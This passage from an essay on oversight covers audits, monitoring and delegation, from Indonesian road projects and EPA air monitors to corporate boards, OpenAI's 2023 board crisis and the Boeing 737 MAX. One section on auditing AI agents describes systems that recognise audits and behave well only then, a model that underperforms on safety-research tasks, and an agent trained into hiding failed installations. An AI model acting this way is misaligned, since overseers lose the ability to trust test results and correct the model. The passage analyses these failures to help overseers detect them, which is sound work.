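The chance of an audit had risen 25-fold, yet almost 20% of the money was still missing, probably because both d and L were too low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts, badly kept ledgers and other breaches of procedure, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main punishment was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken's estimates suggest that when they expected an audit, only about 6% of spending was missing in their villages.

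Some officials may have switched to benefits that the auditors did not look for. In villages that expected an audit, officials' relatives got more of the jobs on the project. Even without the audits, villages reported prices accurately but overstated quantities, presumably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, while few people can tell how much of it is in a road.

### Inspections that polluters can predict

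The deterrence condition assumes that the agent can't tell which items the overseer will audit. If it can, the chance of an audit is zero for all the other items, and no penalty will deter cheating on them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on particles in the air. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, a monitor cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran one day in six. Many sites therefore ran one day in six, and the EPA published the dates before the year began. This schedule covers every day of the week equally, so it would give a representative sample if nobody reacted to it.

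Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days. Air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. When a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, the gap was more than 7%. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and at the other sites it disappeared once a monitor shut down permanently.

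Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions, because a county that fails the standard faces stricter rules and can lose federal highway money. Zou found that officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a warning and ask people to pollute less.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers a later period, 2014 to 2020. At sites that monitored one day in three, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days. The results for sites that monitored one day in six were inconclusive, so they neither confirm nor contradict Zou's. The inspectors found no proof of deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site. But among the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% would go from meeting the standard to failing it if the EPA took the gap into account.

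Pollution was also about 4% higher when monitors that should run every day were off. Those days aren't announced in advance, so one possible explanation is that local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air. Equipment might also fail more often in dirty air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looks for deliberate shutdowns by using local governments' pollution alerts to identify when they expected bad air.

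The EPA agreed to stop publishing the schedule and to use independent measurements to screen sites for suspicious gaps. Withholding the schedule should make it harder for factories to time their emissions, but the state and local agencies that run the monitors will still know the dates, and they also have reasons to want clean readings. The screening could detect gaps caused by either the factories or the agencies.

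### Choosing where to look

Random inspections are hard to predict, but many of them go to places with few problems. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at a group of factories, on the condition that the extra visits were random. According to J-PAL, a research network that supports such experiments, each factory was certain of one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

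The factories' compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections had little effect because they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment's results, the regulator's choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about the factories.

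Better information can make targeting more effective still. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. Its local offices could rarely visit all of them, so a computer picked a random subset for unannounced inspections. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

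Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, is more cautious in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. It points out that the analysis the researchers had planned in advance found a reduction of only 3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That figure probably understates the effect of inspections, because it compares workplaces the lottery picked with those it did not. About a fifth of the workplaces picked were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected within the next three years.

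OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so it matters a lot which ones they choose. OSHA chose its targets by injury rates about two years old. Johnson and colleagues estimate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to predict where a visit would reduce injuries most. Targeting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Their 2024 article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

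The researchers could make these estimates only because the lottery showed how similar workplaces fared with and without an inspection. If a regulator inspects only the workplaces it suspects most, it never learns whether it suspects the right ones.

Targeting also gives agents a reason to stay off the target list. OSHA relied on employers' own injury reports, so an employer could try to avoid a visit by underreporting injuries. According to the appendix to Johnson and colleagues' paper, OSHA checked a random sample of the reports against employers' injury logs. It also added some workplaces to the list because they had reported very low injury rates or none at all.

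An overseer can get most of the benefit of targeting and still keep every agent at risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items look risky and 20% of them are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 900. With d at 70%, the expected results of 50 audits are:

| How the overseer uses 50 audits | Faults found | Chance of an audit for an item that looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.0 | 5% |
| All on risky items | 7.0 | 0% |
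| 40 on risky items, 10 on the rest | 5.7 | 1.1% |

The ten audits of safe-looking items find almost nothing at first. But if agents start hiding faults there, those audits are the overseer's only chance of noticing.

### Waiting for someone to complain

Overseers can also leave most of the watching to the people the work affects. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) described two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by examining a sample of what the agencies do. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to learn about an agency's decisions and object to them, and steps in when they object. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are usually more efficient, so a Congress that patrols little isn't necessarily neglecting its job.

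Alarms take little of the overseer's time and point to places where something has probably gone wrong. But people raise them only if they notice the harm and think a complaint is worth the trouble. When Cigna refused claims, it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Olken also tested alarms, by distributing hundreds of invitations to the village meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing did not fall measurably. Less wage money went missing, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to watch their pay. The invitations made no difference to the money for materials, which was about three-quarters of the total. Everyone in the village loses a little when gravel disappears, so each person can leave the objecting to others.

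Some villages also received anonymous comment forms. These reduced the missing money only when schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms towards their supporters. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part did substantially reduce missing money where there was no audit, but that the effect disappeared where there was one. Villagers may have felt less need to watch the officials if an auditor was going to do it. An overseer who adds more checks may therefore get fewer reports from other people.

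Complaints can also distort the agent's decisions. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, showed that officials whose superiors rely on complaints have a reason to give people what they ask for, even when they should refuse. For example, an inventor may complain about being denied a patent but won't complain about getting one that the law does not allow. The competitors who would object may not hear about it for years. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) found that when outsiders can observe some matters better than others, the overseer controls the agency unevenly, which makes the agency's decisions biased and inconsistent.

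Users of AI systems can also raise alarms. They will complain if a coding agent breaks their website, but not about a wrong answer that convinced them. Their complaints come too late if an error causes a disaster the first time it happens.

### Auditing AI systems

Economists have begun to apply models of this kind to AI. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out how many agents a designer should use and how to reward them, including when another AI agent supervises the team. Ray assumes that AI agents respond to rewards and penalties, which is reasonable for training but may not hold once a system is in use.

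Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns the highest reward on average. If cheating raises a model's score by g and getting caught lowers it by L, a developer can use the deterrence condition to work out how large the penalty must be, whether or not the model understands or fears it. But rare penalties make an unreliable training signal. Suppose the model cheats on half of a batch of 64 attempts, the developer audits 2% of attempts and d is 70%. There is a 64% chance that the audits catch none of the cheating, in which case training on that batch encourages it.

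Once the model is in use, a bad audit changes nothing unless the developer acts on it. A model has no savings or career to lose, and the prospect of being retrained or shut down may not influence it as a fine would influence a company. Fining the company that built or uses the model is more reliable, because the company can lose money and can decide to improve the system.

Checking a sample is better at discovering faults in AI agents than in people, because all copies of a model have the same parameters. If an auditor catches one tiler leaving out the waterproof layer, other tilers may still be honest. But if one copy of a model ignores refunds when it adds up a bill, the others will probably make the same mistake on similar bills. An overseer with time for 300 audits cannot check each of 1,000 human contractors. If the 1,000 agents are instead copies doing similar work, every audit helps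 to find faults they share, and one correction can fix every copy. Copies with different instructions, tools or stored memories may behave differently, so the sample should include each variety.

Any fault that the audits miss is in every copy of the agent. If the copies together do ten million tasks a day, a fault that affects 1 task in 100,000 occurs 100 times a day, but 300 audits have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

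All these calculations fail if the system can recognise an audit. Zou mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official tests and reduced pollution during them. Suppose an AI system recognises 90% of audits and behaves well in those. Then 300 audits reveal only as much as 30 unrecognised ones would, and the chance of finding a fault that otherwise affects 1% of items falls from 88% to 19%. The penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 71 to 714 times the gain. The overseer also sees mostly clean results and may decide to audit less. Training the system on the results could make this worse, because it would penalise bad behaviour mainly in the audits that the system failed to recognise.

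This can happen even when a system isn't planning to deceive anyone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed fewer of the graded items when the same sort of coding work was presented as safety research, so how a task looks can affect how well a model does it. A test that looks different from ordinary work may therefore give a misleading result.

The overseer can avoid this problem by picking ordinary jobs at random after the agent has finished them, because nothing distinguishes those jobs from the rest while the agent is working. Similarly, the villagers in Olken's survey did not know about the engineers' measurements until the engineers arrived. Auditing AI agents this way requires complete records that the agents can't alter, and it can find only faults that leave a trace in those records. The audit also comes too late to prevent harm from the jobs it covers.

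Some dangerous situations are too rare or too harmful to wait for, so overseers will still need artificial tests. They can borrow Zou's method and record something easy to measure about all the work, such as how long the agent spends on each job or how often customers ask for corrections. If the agent regularly takes longer on tests than on ordinary jobs of the same difficulty, it may be treating the tests differently, and overseers should not trust the results.

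## Boards of directors and the managers who inform them

Unlike an auditor who picks finished jobs at random, company directors usually have to rely on managers' own accounts of their work. Outside directors, who have no other job at the company, approve its main plans and advise its chief executive, whom they can dismiss if things go badly. Many of them work full time somewhere else, and most of what they know about the company comes from papers and presentations that its managers prepare.

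In surveys, US directors report spending roughly 250 hours a year on each board seat. At that rate, a board of ten spends 2,500 hours a year, about as many as one hard-working chief executive. Much of the board's time is duplicated, because the directors read the same papers and attend the same meetings. If the company has 5,000 employees who each work 1,800 hours a year, the board has one second for every hour of work it oversees.

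### Formal and real authority

A board has the right to decide, which economists call formal authority. Its managers can still have real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole worked out when this happens in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997).

In their model, a board and a manager choose among several projects that look the same until someone investigates them. At least one project would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick blindly. The board has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the manager has probability e. If the board is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager is informed, the manager proposes the manager's own favourite, and the board accepts because this is better on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

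The manager therefore effectively decides in a share (1 − E)e of cases. If E is 10% and e is 80%, the board decides 10% of the time and the manager 72%, and nothing happens in the other 18%. The board could overrule the manager every time, but if it rejected every proposal it hadn't investigated, it would get a project in only 10% of cases. It does better by approving proposals it doesn't fully understand.

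Let B be the value to the board of its own favourite project, and α the share of that value it gets on average from the manager's favourite. Leaving out the cost of its time, the board can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

A board that investigated more would seem certain to gain. But managers put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the board to impose its own choice, so e falls as E rises. In this made-up example, e is proportional to 1 − E:

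| | Board informed 10% of the time | Board informed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Manager is informed | 80% | 44% |
| Manager effectively decides | 72% | 22% |
| No project | 18% | 28% |
| Value to the board if α is 0.9 | 0.75B | 0.70B |
| Value to the board if α is 0.6 | 0.53B | 0.63B |

When the manager wants nearly the same things as the board, closer control does more harm than good because it reduces the manager's initiative. Closer control is worthwhile when their interests are further apart, if the directors have the time for it.

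The loss of initiative matters only where the overseer depends on the agent for ideas. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and closer monitoring makes people behave better. They also point out that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate.

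### Why a stricter board may learn less

Managers can influence E by choosing how much to tell the board. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager under a board's authority volunteers information only when the share of the possible personal benefit they would get from the board's favourite project is higher than their chance of finding a project that is better for them. A manager who would get half of that benefit from the board's favourite, and has an 80% chance of finding a better project, therefore does better if the board stays uninformed.

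Directors also give advice, so managers have a reason to talk to them. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, studied how a chief executive weighs that advice against the risk of interference. Directors need to know the company's options to advise well, but knowing them also makes it easier for directors to impose their own choice, and a more independent board interferes more.

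For example, suppose that a chief executive gains 2 from good advice and loses 10 when the board takes over a decision. A fully independent board takes over 40% of decisions if the chief executive has shared what they know, and 10% if not. Sharing therefore brings an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than the advice is worth, so the chief executive tells the board nothing. A friendlier board, a third less inclined to interfere, takes over 27% of decisions when informed and 7% when uninformed. Sharing then brings an average loss of only 2, which the advice just offsets, so the chief executive shares. The friendlier board therefore takes over 27% of decisions, compared with 10% for the fully independent board, which acts without knowing the company's options.

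The chief executive tells a fully independent board nothing, but shareholders may still do better with one than with a friendlier board if the directors can often find out the facts elsewhere. Adams and Ferreira show that this stops being true once the directors depend heavily enough on the chief executive for information. Regulators who rely on industry for information face a similar choice.

The sceptical board in Milgrom and Roberts's model can treat silence as bad news because it knows that the manager has something to tell. But in an earlier version of their paper, Adams and Ferreira (2003) point out that directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they need, especially when a decision is unusual.

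Some European countries have two boards, a management board and a supervisory board that monitors the managers. In the model this removes the conflict, because the chief executive can confide in advisers who have no power to interfere. In practice, the advisers would presumably also have to avoid telling the supervisors what they hear.

A chief executive can also keep real authority by making the work harder to follow. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, show that chief executives may prefer complex projects because complexity increases how much they know that the board doesn't. Shareholders can sometimes prevent this by appointing mostly directors who are good at gathering information themselves. Such a board will want to make the investment decision itself, so the chief executive has less to gain from complexity.

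Training can give an AI agent a similar tendency, as in Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that learned to hide failed installations. But an overseer can log an AI agent's actions without its cooperation, and directors cannot get a comparable record of what their chief executive knows.

### Adding outsiders to the board

These models imply that outside directors help where they can easily get information about the company and may do harm where they can't. Comparing companies is a poor way to test this, because a company in trouble may respond by adding outsiders, who then look like the cause. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids much of this problem by using a rule change. From 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules required US listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee.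 Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders whether they were doing well or badly.

The sample in their 2007 draft covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. The share of boards with an independent majority rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% in 2005. To measure how hard it was for outsiders to understand a company, the researchers looked at how many financial analysts followed it, how wrong the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the analysts disagreed.

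More outsiders improved performance at some companies and worsened it at others, with no difference on average. According to the draft by Duchin and colleagues, a typical increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) raised annual profit by 1.6% of assets at companies that were easy to understand and lowered it by 2.2% at companies that were not. For a company with a billion dollars of assets, that is $16 million more or $22 million less profit a year. The published article reports the same pattern, though the figures may differ. Analysts are an imperfect stand-in for directors, who see internal papers. But if those papers had told directors everything they needed, how well analysts understood the company should have mattered much less.

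A second executive on the board gives outside directors someone besides the chief executive to ask. Boumosleh and Reeb's *Inside directors, managerial competition, and the asymmetric information problem* (2009) found more insiders on boards where outsiders had more trouble getting information. Chief executives had lower pay and less influence where insiders held a larger share of the seats, though the difference shrank with each additional insider. These are correlations, and a chief executive who was already weak may have been unable to keep colleagues off the board.

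US boards have moved the other way, toward fewer insiders. In the S&P 500 index of large companies, the chief executive was the only insider on 27% of boards in 2001 and 39% in 2006, according to figures cited in Ravina and Sapienza's *What Do Independent Directors Know?* The rules for committees may also have limited what directors learn from managers. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* points out that directors who spend more of their time in fully independent committees may have fewer chances to question managers.

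### What directors do with their time

Outsiders seldom get to read board minutes, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained them for *What Do Boards Really Do?* from eleven companies in which the Israeli government had a large stake. NBER's 2012 summary of the same title gives the number of companies as nine. It reports 2,459 decisions and updates from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, or about six per meeting.

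The directors had only one option to consider for 99% of the issues they discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive in 3.3% of votes, asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings.

The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the boards were passive, since a chief executive who expects opposition may change a proposal before the meeting. Four chief executives left during the study, and the boards had clearly forced out at least two, though this couldn't be known from public sources. The lack of options is more worrying, because a board with one proposal can compare it only with doing nothing, like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model. The evidence covers a single year at a few state-controlled companies, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that directors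 of other companies, mostly listed US ones, described much the same thing in interviews.

Some directors sit on several boards. At 250 hours each, three seats take 750 hours a year, often on top of a full-time job. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied boards on which most outside directors held at least three seats. Companies with such boards were less profitable, and their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. In that respect, busy independent boards were no different from insider-dominated boards.

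Less successful companies might only be able to attract busy directors, which would make those directors look worse than they are. Share prices are better evidence, because they respond to a change at a particular company. They rose when busy outside directors left. When a director became busy by accepting another board seat, share prices fell at the companies where the director already served.

How directors divide their time between tasks also matters. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied boards where most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored better. Executives received less excess pay and manipulated earnings less, and chief executives who performed badly were more likely to lose their jobs. But the boards gave weaker advice on strategy. The directors may have had less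 time for it, or the chief executive may have told them less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts.

### Directors who knew enough to profit

Some evidence suggests outside directors know more than all this implies. Ravina and Sapienza reasoned that directors who know a lot about their company should do well when they trade its shares. They examined 527,999 trades by executives, independent directors and large outside shareholders at 10,654 US companies between 1986 and 2003.

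When executives bought their company's shares, the shares beat the market by an average of 12.1 percentage points over the next 180 trading days. Purchases by independent directors of the same companies did only 2.1 points worse. Members of the audit committee did better than other independent directors. Directors also sold shares before bad news and before their companies corrected false earnings reports.

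This is strong evidence that directors know something about their company's prospects. But a director can know that the shares are undervalued without knowing whether the chief executive is hiding a safety problem. Only about half of the independent directors traded in a given year, and the others may have known less. The gap also disappeared at companies with the strongest shareholder rights. Directors lagged furthest behind at companies with the weakest rights, where shareholders had the least power to step in themselves and executives beat the market by 21 percentage points.

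In Board Agenda, Collette Kirwan, John Redmond and Niamh Brennan argue that the gap between what directors and managers know is useful, because directors who knew everything the managers knew would have no important questions left to ask. Much of a manager's knowledge comes from daily experience and isn't written down. When an outsider asks for an explanation, the manager has to put that knowledge into words and justify a judgement that perhaps nobody else has examined.

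This is a good argument for asking questions, but a weaker one for knowing little. Suppose a division manager wants to expand a factory and has heard that its largest customer is leaving. If a director asks why the factory needs to grow, the manager may give a fluent answer about rising demand. A director who knows that one customer buys 40% of the output will ask whether that customer has signed a new contract. Kirwan and colleagues accept that boards sometimes fail because someone deliberately withheld information, and a manager can easily answer a general question without revealing what was withheld.

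### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. In November of that year the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its announcement, quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said this was because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. Altman returned within five days, with the support of a reorganised board.

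The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also noted that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

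When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, former director Helen Toner testified that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, had thought that OpenAI's structure would withstand pressure from investors, but the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her concerns about Altman included lying and resistance to oversight.

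Two executives gave similar accounts. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Reuters also reported that he put the evidence into a document at the board's request, and that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

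Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's shift towards making money, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors.

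If the former directors' accounts are right, the problem went beyond the one in Adams and Ferreira's model, where a chief executive may withhold information but never lies. A board can be cautious when it knows it is uninformed, but it has no reason to ask again once it believes a false statement. The board's best source was an insider who sat on it, as Boumosleh and Reeb's findings would suggest, but he needed about a year to build a case.

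In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed board gets its way, but information wasn't enough for OpenAI's board. It had the right to dismiss Altman and evidence it found convincing, but the dismissal could last only if the employees kept working. Aghion and Tirole also consider decisions that are hard to reverse, which a board will overturn only if the harm is large enough. Reversing the choice of chief executive at OpenAI could have destroyed the company. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, quickly began working for Altman's return despite her own concerns about him. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him.

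### Better-resourced boards

Law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon think that ordinary outside directors have too little information, too few resources and too little at stake. In a 2019 proposal called Board 3.0, they recommend adding a few directors who spend far more time on the company, have staff and stand to gain substantially if it does well. Private equity funds already place directors like this at companies they own.

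One full-time director with three assistants would have about 8,000 hours a year, more than three times as many as the other ten directors combined. In the company with 5,000 employees, this would raise the board's time from one second per hour of employees' work to about four. The team would still have to choose carefully where to look, but it could compare a proposal with alternatives the managers had left out. It would also spare the existing directors from doing more monitoring in the same hours, which may have weakened the advice in Faleye and colleagues' study.

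A chief executive's reaction is harder to predict. Directors with their own researchers depend less on what the chief executive tells them, so withholding information achieves less. But the chief executive may also become more guarded with directors who have the time and the motive to interfere. It could help to have the new directors monitor and other directors advise. The board should also hire the staff itself, because staff chosen and promoted by managers would give it more to read but no independent source of information.

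Talking directly to employees below the chief executive costs much less. Directors could meet the heads of finance, law and safety several times a year without the chief executive in the room. These meetings should be routine, because a special request would reveal that someone had complained. People whose careers depend on the chief executive may still say little, so they could speak more safely if the board alone could dismiss them.

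Some checks would take directors almost no time. A company could require its lawyers to tell the board directly whenever they allow a model to skip a safety review. If a model skipped the review and the board had received no message, the directors would know to ask why. If Murati's account is correct, a single question to OpenAI's lawyers would have exposed the false claim. But a rule like this covers only the exceptions someone anticipated, and it works only if someone outside the chief executive's control notices that a review is missing.

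Better information would not have stopped OpenAI's employees from threatening to leave. To prevent that, the board would have needed to explain its reasons to them convincingly and have a successor ready who supported the decision.

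## Regulators and auditors who depend on those they inspect

Regulators have legal powers that most directors lack, and the firms they inspect can't dismiss them. Regulators can still depend on those firms for information and expertise. A firm may also pay its inspector, offer the inspector a job later, or decide whether to let an outside inspector in.

These kinds of dependence need different remedies. A higher salary doesn't help inspectors who can't follow the technology, and well-trained inspectors still can't judge records that nobody shows them. People often call all of these regulatory capture, meaning that an agency serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

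### When only the industry understands the industry

A regulator can end up favouring an industry without taking anything from it, as the political scientist Nolan McCarty showed in *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017). In his model, an agency needs to know what a rule would do in practice, and the firm it regulates knows this much better. The more complex the industry, the harder it is for the agency to find this out on its own, and the closer the rules come to what the firm wants.

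As a simplified example, suppose a regulator has to set the safety reserve that a bank must hold. Only the bank knows the right figure, and it would like one 3 percentage points lower. The regulator wants to minimize the square of its error, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones.

| | Simple bank | Complex bank |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible right figures | 9% to 11% | 1% to 19% |
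| Average squared error if the regulator sets 10% | 0.33 | 27 |
| Squared error if the bank chooses | 9 | 9 |

The regulator should overrule the simple bank and defer to the complex one, even though the complex bank's reserve will then be 3 points too low. It could add 3 points to whatever the complex bank proposes, but the bank would expect this and propose less. The regulator could also do its own study of the complex bank, but the study is worth at most 9 to it because it can always defer instead, while the cost of a study keeps rising with complexity.

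The regulator in this example is honest and wants exactly what the public wants. It has formal authority over the reserve, but the complex bank has real authority. McCarty also found that when the agency and the firm want very different things, greater complexity can lead to lighter regulation or none.

Firms can also give an agency too much information. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how this happens. US agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important point. A company that leaves a point out may be unable to raise it in court later, so it has good reason to submit everything. The law sets hardly any limit on length.

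An official reading 250 words a minute would need 333 hours to read 10,000 pages of 500 words each. Volunteers and small charities have even less time than the agency, so many give up, and the agency hears mostly from the industry. Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when a company withholds nothing, because a document that nobody has time to read is almost as well hidden as one that was never handed over.

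*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, 2011) measured who took part in making 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Industry also submitted over 80% of the later comments, compared with about 4% from public interest groups. These figures don't show that the rules were bad, since companies do know more about their own emissions. But an agency that hears almost entirely from industry has little chance of learning what industry left out.

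### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. US law has long allowed the FAA to delegate such work to manufacturers' staff, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, or one for every 33 delegates.

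The FAA also delegated a larger share of the work to Boeing as the project went on. It delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early on and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the 2020 *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. The original version acted only when the plane was both pitched up steeply and under unusually high force, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then act on a single sensor's reading, and could do so repeatedly.

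Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents that explained this change. According to the Inspector General, some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not.

Boeing had also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed while it still thought the software would act only in rare conditions. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required such training.

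The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in its 2020 *Final Committee Report* on the plane that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the test. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced possible undue pressure. An engineer who raises a problem on the FAA's behalf may delay a project that their managers' careers depend on.

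Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. An international team of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had described MCAS in fragments, so FAA staff never assessed it as a whole. The team also found that the FAA had too few specialists overseeing Boeing. Three months later, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it.

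Both can be right, since delegation had worked on many earlier planes and the FAA could not have hired another 1,500 engineers quickly. The more specific fault was that the FAA relied on Boeing's account of what was new and risky when deciding what to delegate. If a company describes a system as a minor addition, the overseer has no reason to spend scarce time on it.

Lack of information was only part of the problem. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing left the software as it was. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

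In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The planes returned to service in the United States after 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show a problem, and can't overpower the pilots. Congress changed the rules for delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical systems and changes to them, and the FAA approves individual delegates. Delegates can talk to FAA staff directly, and company managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

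These changes make the FAA more likely to hear about a problem, but only if someone at the company recognises it and reports it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, told a Senate committee that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on audits of paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in the factory, where they could inspect the planes directly.

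### Auditors whom the factory hires

Boeing's delegates worked for the company they checked. Outside auditors can also depend on the firm they inspect, because in many industries it chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested the effects of this arrangement in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the same regulator that later doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants.

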